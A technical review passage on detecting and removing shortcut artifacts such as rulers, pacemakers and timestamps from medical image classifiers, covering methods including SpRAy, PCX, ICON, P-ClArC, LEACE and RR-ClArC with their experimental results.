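$$p_k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\nu};\ \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each Gaussian represents one typical strategy for reaching the diagnosis. Its mean **μ** gives the relevance of each neuron in that strategy, its covariance Σ gives the spread around the mean, and its weight λ is roughly the share of images that follow the strategy. A person inspects the images closest to each mean.

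To look for unusual neurons, Pahde and colleagues compute the cosine distance between every pair of columns and draw a two-dimensional map that places neurons with similar uses close together. They then inspect the images for which an isolated neuron had the highest relevance. This method assumes that the network has many neurons for each real diagnostic feature, so an unusual neuron will be isolated on the map. The same comparison works for directions that combine many neurons, which helps when no single neuron represents the artifact.

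Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) proposed a version, DORA, that needs no dataset. For each neuron, DORA generates an artificial image that excites the neuron as strongly as possible, feeds the image into the network and records how strongly the other neurons respond. Neurons with similar records probably detect similar things, and a neuron whose record is unlike the rest may detect a shortcut. This method could suit a hospital that has a model but not its training images.

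### What the searches found

Pahde and colleagues tested these methods on four public datasets. They looked for artifacts already present and for one they had inserted into a single class of each dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Existing artifacts | Inserted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion | Ruler, band-aid, skin marking, reflection | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
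| HyperKvasir, 10,662 endoscopy images | Disease or no disease | Insertion tube, mostly without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart | Pacemaker, mostly with enlarged heart | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL, 21,837 electrical heart traces (ECGs) | 23 heart conditions | None studied | Constant signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of traces with a thickened left ventricle |

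The inserted artifacts became strong shortcuts. One ResNet50 skin model classified 87% of test images correctly without the circle, but 28% when every image had it.

The next table compares three searches on six artifacts. All three searches use relevance scores from inside the network. "Outlying" means the affected images or neurons formed a group apart from the rest of the map.

| Artifact and network | Grouping images (SpRAy) | Strategies (PCX) | Grouping neurons |
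|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, ResNet50 | Outlying group | Found | Outlying group |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | Outlying group | Found | Group, not outlying |
| Insertion tube, VGG16 | Group, not outlying | Found | Group, not outlying |
| Pacemaker, VGG16 | Outlying group | No clear strategy | Outlying group |
| Brightness, VGG16 | Outlying group | Found | Missed |
| Constant signal, ECG network | Group, not outlying | Found | Outlying group |

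The original form of SpRAy, which used pixel heat maps, clearly grouped the melanoma images with the black circle but left those with rulers scattered. A version that used relevance from inside the network grouped the ruler images too. It also found band-aids among images of ordinary moles, and reflections and skin markings among images of benign keratoses. DORA found neurons for rulers and white hairs.

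Brightness was hard to find by examining neurons. No neuron stood out from the others, and brightness was not an obvious common feature of the example images for the neurons involved.

PCX's most worrying miss was in a vision transformer, a newer network design, trained on the endoscopy images with timestamps. PCX found no strategy centred on the timestamp, only strategies that differed in clinically valid features. Yet the transformer's accuracy fell from 93% to 42% when every image had a timestamp, the largest fall among the three networks tested on that dataset.

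Each artifact turned up in at least one search, but Pahde and colleagues knew what they were looking for. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut in advance has to recognise it from a handful of example images, and would probably succeed less often.

A shortcut can also be too common to look odd. The constant signal was in half of the ECGs in its class, and these formed a large, ordinary-looking group. PCX handled this case better, as one of its strategies covered 50% of the test traces, the same share that had the inserted signal. In the X-rays described earlier, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a chest tube, so the odd group might well be the untreated patients, and a reviewer who trusted the map would then question the wrong images.

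An odd strategy is not always a mistake, because a rare but genuine sign of disease can also produce a small, isolated group. For ordinary moles, PCX found a strategy based on red skin. The redness could come from the camera, the patient's skin tone or the lesion, and relevance scores can't be used to distinguish these causes. Rane and colleagues count red colour as an artifact and found it somewhat more often in this class (a correlation of 0.22), but that does not establish whether it has medical meaning. A dermatologist has to decide that, preferably with the developer.

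### From a few images to a labelled dataset

Once a search has produced a few affected images, labelling the rest is a loop:

1. Fit a CAV **v** that separates the affected images from the others.
2. Score every image currently labelled as clean by projecting its activations onto the CAV, $s(x) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x)$.
3. Inspect the images with the highest scores and correct their labels.
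4. Refit the CAV and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Pahde and colleagues used SVM weights here instead of a pattern-CAV, since the aim is to detect the artifact. They measured how well the scores ranked images by AUROC and by average precision, which is more demanding when an artifact is rare. Average precision is found by taking, at each artifact image in the ranked list, the share of images so far that have the artifact, and then averaging these shares. It is 1 if all the artifact images come first. For timestamps at the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the AUROC was 0.98 but the average precision was only 0.43, so someone working down the list would still meet many clean images.

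Other rankings were much better. At the best layer of VGG16, CAVs reached an average precision of 1.00 for band-aids, 0.93 for rulers and 0.87 for pacemakers, compared with 0.44, 0.68 and 0.52 for the best single neurons in the same network. In ResNet50, however, one neuron ranked pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, against 0.83 for the best CAV. The choice of layer also mattered, as a pacemaker CAV from an early layer of VGG16 scored only 0.16.

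Some images that seemed to be ranked wrongly were mislabelled. When the team displayed high-scoring images labelled as having no ruler or no pacemaker, the objects were there. The team found a barely visible ink marking in the same way.

The loop brings up images that resemble those already found, so images with a kind of ruler missing from the first group may score low and never be shown to a person. Inspecting a random sample of low-scoring images as well would catch some of these.

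The same CAV can supply masks for methods such as RRR. To make a mask, one multiplies the activations by the CAV entries, as in the maps described earlier, traces the products back to the pixels with relevance propagation and applies a threshold. Pahde and colleagues measured the overlap between these masks and the true outlines by dividing the area that both covered by the area that either covered. The best result was 0.68 for timestamps but 0.16 for the black circle, because the networks responded to its rim and not to the whole dark area. A mask with low overlap can still be useful, since RRR on VGG16 worked about as well with the automatic masks as with the true ones.

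### Does the model rely on the concept?

An accurate ruler CAV may only mean that rulers go along with melanoma in the images used for the audit. Rane and colleagues designed ICON, short for Independent Canonical Concepts, to separate such concepts from learned shortcuts. The user supplies images with labels for the diagnosis and for as many concepts as possible. ICON then divides the variance of a layer's activations into shares:

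$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Imp(*c*ₖ) is the share credited to concept *k*, where the diagnosis counts as one of the concepts, and σ² is the share that none of these concepts explains.

ICON first uses partial least squares to find combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it then credits the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones leave unexplained. If timestamps tend to appear on images with black circles, and the model responds only to the circles, the circles should get the credit for the variance they share.

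To test this, Rane and colleagues trained ten VGG16 skin models, varying the share of melanomas with the circle from 0% to 90%. At the output, the circle's share of the total for all listed concepts rose from about 0% to 43%. They then audited the model trained without circles, using sets of images in which the correlation between circles and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The correct share was zero for every set. ICON gave less than 1%, while a linear probe's estimate rose with the correlation, reaching 12%. In a similar test with timestamps, ICON again gave less than 1%, pattern-CAVs gave about 9%, and classifier CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11%.

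ICON identified sex as a shortcut in a model that detected binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. Retraining the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced its accuracy to 53.3%, close to guessing. This drop supports ICON's result, but it also shows that the model had learned little about drinking.

ICON cannot identify a shortcut that is missing from the user's list. A large unexplained share can indicate a missing shortcut, but it can also arise when the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly. If nearly every melanoma in the audit images had a circle, and few other lesions did, the rule for shared variance might also attribute the model's use of the circle to the diagnosis. Rane and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring reliance on the circle with images in which only 10% of melanomas had one. ICON users should probably choose audit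 images in which the suspected artifact and the disease are only weakly linked.

### Searching with words

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested thousands of ordinary words instead of a short list of suspected shortcuts. They used a separate model, trained on images and captions, to score how well each word fits each image. They then used linear regression to predict those scores from the activations of the model under study, which gave a CAV for each word. Finally, they ranked the words by how strongly the studied model's answer changes along their CAVs.

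The team asked OpenFlamingo-4B, an open model that accepts images and text, whether 400 chest X-rays were normal or abnormal, and tested about 10,000 words as concepts that might influence its answers. "Wiring" was among the concepts that most strongly pushed the answer toward "abnormal". The X-rays that best matched the word showed pacemaker wires, ECG leads and other devices, which suggest that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The ranking and the example images make wiring a plausible shortcut, but adding or removing the wires would test this directly.

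Janizek and colleagues ran such a test on skin images. The words "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) had ranked highly, but the best-matching images showed skin-marking ink, so a word can help find a concept without describing it accurately. Purple dots drawn on generated pictures of skin changed the model's estimate of malignancy as the ranking had predicted. The dots had this effect on darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on lighter skin only when the prompt had none.

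In further tests on drawings of simple shapes, Janizek and colleagues reversed the link between a misleading feature and the label after training. Their method still correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates words with the model's answers. Janizek and colleagues' method did not work for left versus right or top versus bottom, so it might miss a shortcut that depends on position.

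In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) had a model write the descriptions itself. They trained it on unlabelled nature photographs to produce phrases that fit one image better than others, then ran it on 29,967 skin images. The phrases included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", which describe the calibration patches found beside benign lesions.

Choosing which phrases to filter on still required labels. Xiang and colleagues ranked groups of phrases by how well they identified images from the archive collection with the patches, and kept the top ten. These flagged 6,463 training images, with 95.5% precision (the share of flagged images that were correct) and 83.4% recall (the share of patch images that were flagged). The team removed the flagged images, retrained a linear classifier, and pasted patches onto malignant lesions that the classifier had got right. With the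 patches added, it got 59.9% of these lesions wrong, compared with 74.9% for the classifier trained on all the images. One likely reason the error remained large is that the filter missed some images. The precision and recall imply that about 1,200 patch images stayed in the training set.

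## How is a concept removed without retraining the model?

With a CAV and a set of labelled images, a developer can correct a trained model by inserting a step between the chosen layer and the head. This step changes an image's activations to suppress the artifact. The network's weights stay the same, unlike in the brief retraining with a penalty that Pahde and colleagues used to compare CAVs.

### Projection with P-ClArC

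Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), the training-free member of the ClArC family, gives every image the same value along the CAV. Let **v** be the CAV, scaled to length 1, and let **z**⁻ be the mean activations of images without the artifact. P-ClArC replaces the activations **a** with

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{z}^-)$$

The term **a** − **z**⁻ is the difference between the image and the average clean image. Multiplying it by **v**ᵀ gives a single number, how far apart the two are along the CAV. Multiplying that number by **v** gives a list as long as **a**. P-ClArC subtracts this list from **a**, which leaves everything perpendicular to the CAV unchanged. For example, if an image has the value 7 along the ruler CAV and the average clean image has the value 2, P-ClArC subtracts 5**v**.

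Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, derive this as the smallest possible edit. They look for the point **a**′ closest to **a** that has the same value along the CAV as the average clean image, so that **v** · **a**′ = **v** · **z**⁻. The points that meet this condition form a flat surface perpendicular to **v**, so the shortest path from **a** to it runs along **v**. This means **a**′ = **a** − λ**v** for some number λ, and substituting this into the condition gives λ = **v** · (**a** − **z**⁻).

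Setting the value to zero instead of the clean average would also remove the ruler, but it could give the head activations unlike any it was trained on. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* takes the average over clean images from the class that had the artifact, which leaves the score of a typical clean image in that class unchanged. Averaging over all images of that class, with and without the artifact, would move the model's decision boundary toward the midpoint between the classes.

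If the head is a weighted sum, the correction amounts to a change in its weights. Let **W**ₖ be the head's weights for diagnosis *k*. Then

$$\mathbf{W}_k \cdot \mathbf{a}' = \big(\mathbf{W}_k - (\mathbf{W}_k \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}\big) \cdot \mathbf{a} + \text{constant}$$

For a linear head, the new weights are the old ones without their component along the CAV, **v**. A more complicated head receives activations that no longer vary along **v**, so its output cannot depend on that direction either. Every score therefore has exactly zero sensitivity along **v** after the correction. This would be true of any **v**, even a random one, so it is not evidence that rulers no longer affect the model's predictions.

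To remove several artifacts at once, P-ClArC puts their CAVs side by side as the columns of a matrix **V** and uses

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{V}(\mathbf{V}^\top\mathbf{V})^{-1}\mathbf{V}^\top(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{z}^-)$$

where **z**⁻ is now the mean over images with none of the artifacts. The inverse in the middle prevents double counting. Suppose the CAVs for rulers and ink have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An image one unit out along the ruler CAV is then also half a unit out along the ink CAV, and subtracting both amounts separately would overshoot.

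P-ClArC assumes that the network encodes all other concepts in directions perpendicular to the CAV **v**, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* calls a strong assumption. If it holds, clean images hardly differ from one another along **v**, and the correction barely changes them. If skin paleness also varies along **v**, the correction sets that part of the paleness signal to the same average value for every patient.

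### What the projection does to the ruler example

In the two-activation example from the discussion of classifier weights, the activations were (2*t* + *η*, *η*), where *t* is 1 if a ruler is present and *η* is the darkness of the lesion. Suppose we measure darkness from its average, so that *η* has mean zero, and the head now scores melanoma by adding the two activations. The score is 2*t* + 2*η*, so a ruler raises it by 2.

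The ruler classifier's weights point along (1, −1). Projecting out that direction changes both activations to *t* + *η*, but their sum is still 2*t* + 2*η*. The diagnosis doesn't change because the head uses only the sum.

Projecting out the pattern direction, (1, 0), gives (0, *η*) and a score of *η*. This removes the ruler's effect, but also half of the effect of darkness, because the first activation contained both.

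Some older methods used the classifier's direction and repeated the procedure. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a classifier, projects out its weights, fits another to what is left, and continues until no classifier can predict the concept. In the ruler example, the second round would find and remove the direction (1, 1), leaving no information.

### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the ruler from this example without losing any darkness. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear model can learn nothing about a concept from the activations exactly when images with and without the concept have the same mean activations.

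A linear model's average output over a group of images equals its output at the group's mean. For the usual (convex) measures of error, the model's average error on a group is at least as large as if it gave every image that average output. If the two groups have the same mean, they also have the same average output, so guessing that output for every image does at least as well as the model. If the means differ, a linear model can beat the best constant guess by varying its output slightly along the direction between them.

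We now need the edit that makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Let **d** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋ be the difference between the mean activations with and without the ruler, which is the pattern-CAV before scaling. Let **μ** be the mean over all images and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of activations varies together. A linear edit subtracts **N**(**a** − **μ**) from each activation vector **a**, for some matrix **N**. The means then differ by **d** − **Nd**, so they are equal if **Nd** = **d**.

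Many matrices satisfy this, including the one that P-ClArC uses with a pattern-CAV from the same images. LEACE picks the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Each row **n**ᵢ of the matrix adds **n**ᵢᵀΣ**n**ᵢ to that average and must satisfy **n**ᵢ · **d** = *d*ᵢ. Minimising the first under the second makes every row a multiple of the same list of weights, **w** = Σ⁺**d**, and the edit becomes

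$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\;\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}}$$

The superscript + denotes a pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. Up to scale, **w** is the weight vector of a linear classifier for rulers, fitted by least squares. LEACE therefore moves activations along the pattern direction, by an amount measured along the classifier's direction.

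Belrose and colleagues write the same edit in a form that also covers concepts with more than two values:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here Σ^{+1/2} rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the part along the rescaled pattern direction, and Σ^{1/2} undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that *P* keeps a single direction for a yes/no concept.

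In the ruler example, **d** is (2, 0) and **w** points along (1, −1). If a fraction *p* of the images have a ruler, **w** gives *t* − *p*, which doesn't depend on darkness. LEACE subtracts (*t* − *p*)(2, 0), leaving (*η* + 2*p*, *η*). The head's score is now 2*η* plus a constant, so the ruler has no effect and darkness keeps its full effect.

The constant 2*p* appears because LEACE moves images toward the mean of all images, while P-ClArC moves them toward the clean mean. This difference matters if a hospital keeps the old head and its alarm threshold, since every clean image now scores slightly higher. Replacing **μ** with the clean mean **μ**₋ removes the shift and preserves the guarantee, because adding the same constant to every image keeps the two means equal.

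This result depends on rulers and darkness being independent. Otherwise **d** includes some darkness, as the pattern-CAV did earlier, and LEACE removes real evidence of disease. The example also assumes that the classifier reads the ruler without error. With real activations, the reading contains some noise from other features, and LEACE subtracts that too.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on language models by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, from first to last, because editing one layer changes the activations of the next. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which also makes the group means equal but does not adjust for correlations between activations, raised it to 3.24, which suggests that the adjustment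 reduces the harm to the model's predictions. Removing random directions had no measurable effect.

In BERT, a smaller model, INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a classifier could still detect the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Correcting only some images

P-ClArC and LEACE both change the activations for every image, although most skin photographs contain no ruler. Bareeva and colleagues proposed a reactive version of P-ClArC that first decides which artifacts, if any, to remove for each image. If there are none, the activations go to the head unchanged. Otherwise, the method applies the projection for those artifacts and runs the head again.

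They tested two conditions for correcting an image, separately and together:

- **Predicted class.** Each artifact has a list of diagnoses it is known to favor, and the model removes the artifact only if its first answer is on that list. Band-aids, for example, go with ordinary moles in ISIC 2019, so the model corrects for a band-aid only after it has called the lesion an ordinary mole.
- **Detected artifact.** A linear SVM reads the activations and decides whether the artifact is present.

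A developer could also use relevance scores to check whether the artifact affected this particular diagnosis, or leave the decision to a doctor.

The case for a reactive method is that P-ClArC's assumption fails in practice. In a ResNet-18 skin model, Bareeva and colleagues found that clean images varied considerably along the CAV for light reflections. The images with the highest values showed pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. In a network trained on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, one artifact's CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of a class of birds.

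The team made these unusually good CAVs by applying the pattern method to pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact. For reflections in ResNet-18, the CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the true change in activations, compared with 0.47 for a pattern-CAV made from ordinary photographs and 0.33 for SVM weights from the same photographs. For band-aids, the corresponding figures were 0.41, 0.17 and 0.16.

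### The bird and skin experiments

In the first bird experiment, the team added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1. The networks learned to predict class 1 whenever an image contained the box, so the class condition was a prediction of class 1.

The skin experiment used ISIC 2019 and removed band-aid, skin-marking and reflection artifacts together. The class conditions were ordinary mole for band-aids, benign keratosis for reflections, and either class for skin markings. For the biased test set, the team pasted a reflection onto every image. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent on clean images, then on images with the box or the pasted reflection.

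| Images and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC on every image | Reactive: class | Reactive: artifact | Reactive: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100 | 40.1 / 100 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| Birds, VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
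| Skin, ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Ordinary P-ClArC did badly. The clean accuracies of 40.1% and 59.9% for the birds add up to 100%, which suggests that the corrected ResNet-18 put every bird in class 0 and the corrected VGG16 put every bird in class 1. The 100% accuracy on images with the box therefore doesn't show that the correction worked, because a model that puts every bird in class 0 gets all of those images right.

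Something similar probably happened to EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the eight lesion types, fell from 82.0 to 8.5. A model that labeled every image as the most common type, ordinary moles, would score almost exactly 8.5. The choice of reference point may partly explain the drop. The team drew its clean examples from the classes linked to the artifacts, so the projection probably gave melanomas the values typical of benign lesions.

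The reactive versions nearly always preserved accuracy on clean images. For the birds, though, only ResNet-18 also became more accurate on images with the box. With VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, no reactive version beat the uncorrected model on those images, so clean accuracy stayed the same mainly because the correction had no useful effect.

On skin, the class condition gave the best balance. It raised accuracy on images with a reflection by 9.4, 27.6 and 7.8 points in the three networks, at a cost of 0, 1.3 and 6.7 points on clean images. Even the best result for each network was still about 20 to 24 points below the uncorrected model's accuracy on clean images. (Some of that gap may come from reflections that hid part of the lesion.)

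A second bird experiment tested how the damage grows with the number of artifacts. It used ten classes, with up to ten kinds of background object added to half of the training images of class 0. Removing all ten with P-ClArC cut accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet-18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. Guessing would give about 10%. With both conditions combined, the accuracies were 93.3%, 91.8% and 83.4%, respectively.

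Reactive correction leaves some images untouched, but it can sharply reduce accuracy on those it changes. In the second experiment, every version of the correction reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on birds with background objects from 97% to 1.5% or less. On skin photographs with real artifacts, the same network's accuracy fell from 83.9% to about 60% with every version, while the other two networks' accuracy changed by only a few points. Some loss was likely because the artifacts in these photographs mostly pointed to the right diagnosis, but a fall this large suggests that the projection also removed other useful information.

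### When the detector is wrong

If a detector misses a ruler, the image goes to the head uncorrected and the shortcut has its full effect. If it detects a ruler that is not there, the correction damages a clean image as much as ordinary P-ClArC would.

Every test image for the VGG16 skin model had a reflection, so an ideal detector would have triggered the correction every time and matched P-ClArC's 56.8%. The artifact condition reached only 27.6%, compared with 20.1% without correction. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to conditions that fail to trigger when they should.

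Yet the reflection detector for VGG16 had an accuracy of 93.4% on held-out photographs. The team allowed up to five clean images for each one with the artifact, and at five to one, a detector could reach that accuracy while missing 40% of the reflections. The detectors were also trained on real reflections, and the network may have processed the pasted ones differently. A hospital that wants to use a reactive method should therefore measure the detector's sensitivity on images from its own cameras.

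The class condition depends on the model's first answer, so it does nothing when the artifact pushes the model toward a diagnosis that is not on the list. Even when it triggers the projection, the projection may not work. In the VGG16 bird model, the condition applied whenever the network answered "class 1", but the network answered "class 1" again after the projection.

A correction may leave much of the artifact's influence in place even when it triggers. Bareeva and colleagues measured the share of pixel relevance that fell on the artifact. For pasted reflections in VGG16, applying P-ClArC to every image reduced this share from 46.3% to 21.1%. Applying it only under the class condition reduced the share to 27.2%, and only under the artifact condition to 38.6%. They conclude that suppressing one direction is not always enough.

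### Labels, computing and reversibility

| | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for fitting | Artifact present or absent | The same, plus a list of affected diagnoses if the class condition is used | Artifact present or absent |
| What to compute beforehand | A CAV and a clean mean | The same, plus a detector for the artifact condition | Two group means and a covariance matrix |
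| Work for each new image | One projection | A check, then for some images a projection and a second run of the head | One projection |
| Images changed | All | Those that meet the condition | All |

None of the methods requires diagnoses for the images used for fitting, though matching the diagnoses in the two groups gives a better CAV. Nobody has to label new images either. Delzer and Bender chose P-ClArC for their comparison of correction methods partly because it takes little computing.

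LEACE takes more computation to fit because of the covariance matrix. For *n* images and *m* activations, the work grows as *nm*² + *m*³. With 10,000 images and the 1,024 averaged activations of DenseNet-121, that is about ten billion multiplications, which take seconds on an ordinary computer. The same network's 50,176 activations before averaging would need a matrix of 2.5 billion entries, so LEACE is better suited to averaged layers and embeddings. Applying the finished edit takes little computation in either case.

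Fitting a large matrix also takes many images. LEACE guarantees equal mean activations for images with and without the concept only on the images used to fit it. He and colleagues show that the squared difference between the means on new images, measured after the rescaling, grows in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of fitting images. If only a hundred of the fitting images show a tube, the estimate of the tube's direction will be rough, however many images without a tube there are.

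Deleting the inserted step undoes any of the three corrections and restores the model's original behavior, but the original activations cannot be recovered from the corrected ones. After a projection, images that differed only along the removed direction have identical activations, so no later step can distinguish them. A hospital that shares corrected embeddings should therefore keep the originals, in case the correction also removed information about the disease.

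### What a linear method leaves for non-linear readers

Equal means prevent linear models from detecting a concept, but other differences can remain. Suppose one activation is always 0 without a ruler and, with a ruler, is −1 or +1 equally often. Its mean is 0 in both groups, so LEACE does not change it, and it cannot be used to detect the ruler linearly. But its square is always 0 without a ruler and 1 with one, so a model that squares the activation can still detect the ruler every time.

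He and colleagues measured how much such information real embeddings contain. They applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four general-purpose image models, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They then trained new models to detect the erased attribute. On the data used to fit LEACE, linear models had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On photographs of people not in that data, linear models averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

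They also erased chest tubes from embeddings of 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, made with RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays. A pneumothorax was present in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others, so the diagnosis alone says a lot about the tube. To set this aside, the team compared images with the same diagnosis. Logistic regression detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.822 before LEACE and 0.606 after it. When the team could choose between logistic regression and a small neural network, the AUROC fell only from 0.870 to 0.771. (LEACE equalises the means over all images and not within each diagnosis, which is one reason why even the linear model stayed above 0.5.)

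It is much harder to erase a concept so that non-linear classifiers can't detect it either. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call this largely an open problem. Their method, tested on text embeddings, searches for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the mean, similar in the groups with and without the concept. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of the other information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every possible classifier without destroying other information, unless the user knows in detail how the data arose.

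For a model with a fixed head, the remaining information may do little harm, because the head learned its weights on uncorrected activations and cannot adapt to use new traces of the ruler. If the head is a weighted sum, its average score is the same with and without the artifact, at least on the images used to fit LEACE. This is not guaranteed for a head with several layers or for one that a hospital trains from scratch on corrected embeddings. Reactive correction gives a new head another way to detect the artifact, because all images corrected for a given artifact have exactly the same value along its CAV, and clean images rarely have that value.

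Even a linear head can regain some bias when refitted. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies and used the embeddings to predict each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the model correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158.

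## How is a concept vector used to retrain the model briefly?

A projection changes the activations that reach the head, but the head keeps the weights it learned when the shortcut was available. If it relied on rulers and learned little about lesions, removing the ruler concept leaves a weak classifier. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little longer in small steps, lets the head learn to use other features. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* also distinguishes suppressing an artifact with P-ClArC from fine-tuning a model, which can unlearn the artifact.

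In the earlier example, the head added the activations (2*t* + *η*, *η*), where *t* marks a ruler and *η* is darkness. Projecting out the pattern direction removed the ruler's effect but also half the effect of darkness. Fine-tuning can instead lower the head's first weight from 1 to 0 and raise its second from 1 to 2. The score becomes 2*η*, so the ruler has no effect and darkness keeps its full effect.

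### A-ClArC: adding the artifact to every class

Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC) adds the artifact's signal to images of all classes, so that the artifact no longer predicts any one class. It uses the same formula as P-ClArC, but replaces the clean mean with the mean activations of images that have the artifact. A-ClArC adds the signal only during fine-tuning, to a random share of the images, and leaves their diagnoses unchanged. The layers up to the CAV's layer stay fixed, because changing them would make the CAV outdated.

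Suppose 20% of melanomas and no other lesions have a timestamp, so a timestamp always means melanoma. If A-ClArC adds the timestamp signal to a random half of all images, 60% of melanomas and 50% of other lesions will have it. The signal is then only weak evidence of melanoma.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* tested A-ClArC on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues applied it to skin models, fine-tuning only the last layers for ten epochs (passes through the training images). They had inserted a short text into some training images of one class. With the text on every test image, A-ClArC raised accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4% in EfficientNet-B0, but only from 35.6% to 45.3% in ResNet-18 and from 19.1% to 21.0% in VGG16. They concluded that the text's signal was too strong in VGG16 for the last layer alone to learn a different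 strategy. For real band-aids, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in all three networks.

The share of pixel relevance that fell on the artifact hardly changed. In EfficientNet-B0 it rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, although accuracy improved by 49 points. Pahde and colleagues suggest that A-ClArC encourages a network to develop other strategies without directly penalizing its use of the artifact.

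### RR-ClArC: penalizing sensitivity to the artifact

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added such a penalty. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the head to minimize

$$L(x) = L_{\text{class}}(x) + \lambda\,\Big(\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\big[\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{a}(x))\big]\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the model gives the correct diagnosis a high probability. In the second term, **h** is the list of the head's scores, **m** contains one number for each diagnosis, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If **m** contains 1 for one diagnosis and 0 for the others, the expression inside the large brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV uses. RR-ClArC penalizes the size of this sensitivity, whereas TCAV keeps only its sign.

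In the ruler example, if the head's weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the CAV is (1, 0), the penalty is λ*w*₁². The penalty pushes *w*₁ toward zero, and the classification loss raises *w*₂ to compensate.

Setting every entry of **m** to 1 would seem the natural way to cover all the diagnoses, but their sensitivities can cancel. If a ruler raises the melanoma score by 3 and lowers the mole score by 3, the sum is zero and so is the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each entry a random sign, +1 or −1, for each image. Writing $S_k$ for the sensitivity of diagnosis *k*, the average penalty over the random signs is

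$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k m_k S_k\Big)^2\Big] = \lambda\sum_k S_k^2$$

because the cross terms average to zero. This is zero only if every diagnosis is insensitive to the artifact. In tests on VGG16, random signs worked slightly better than all ones.

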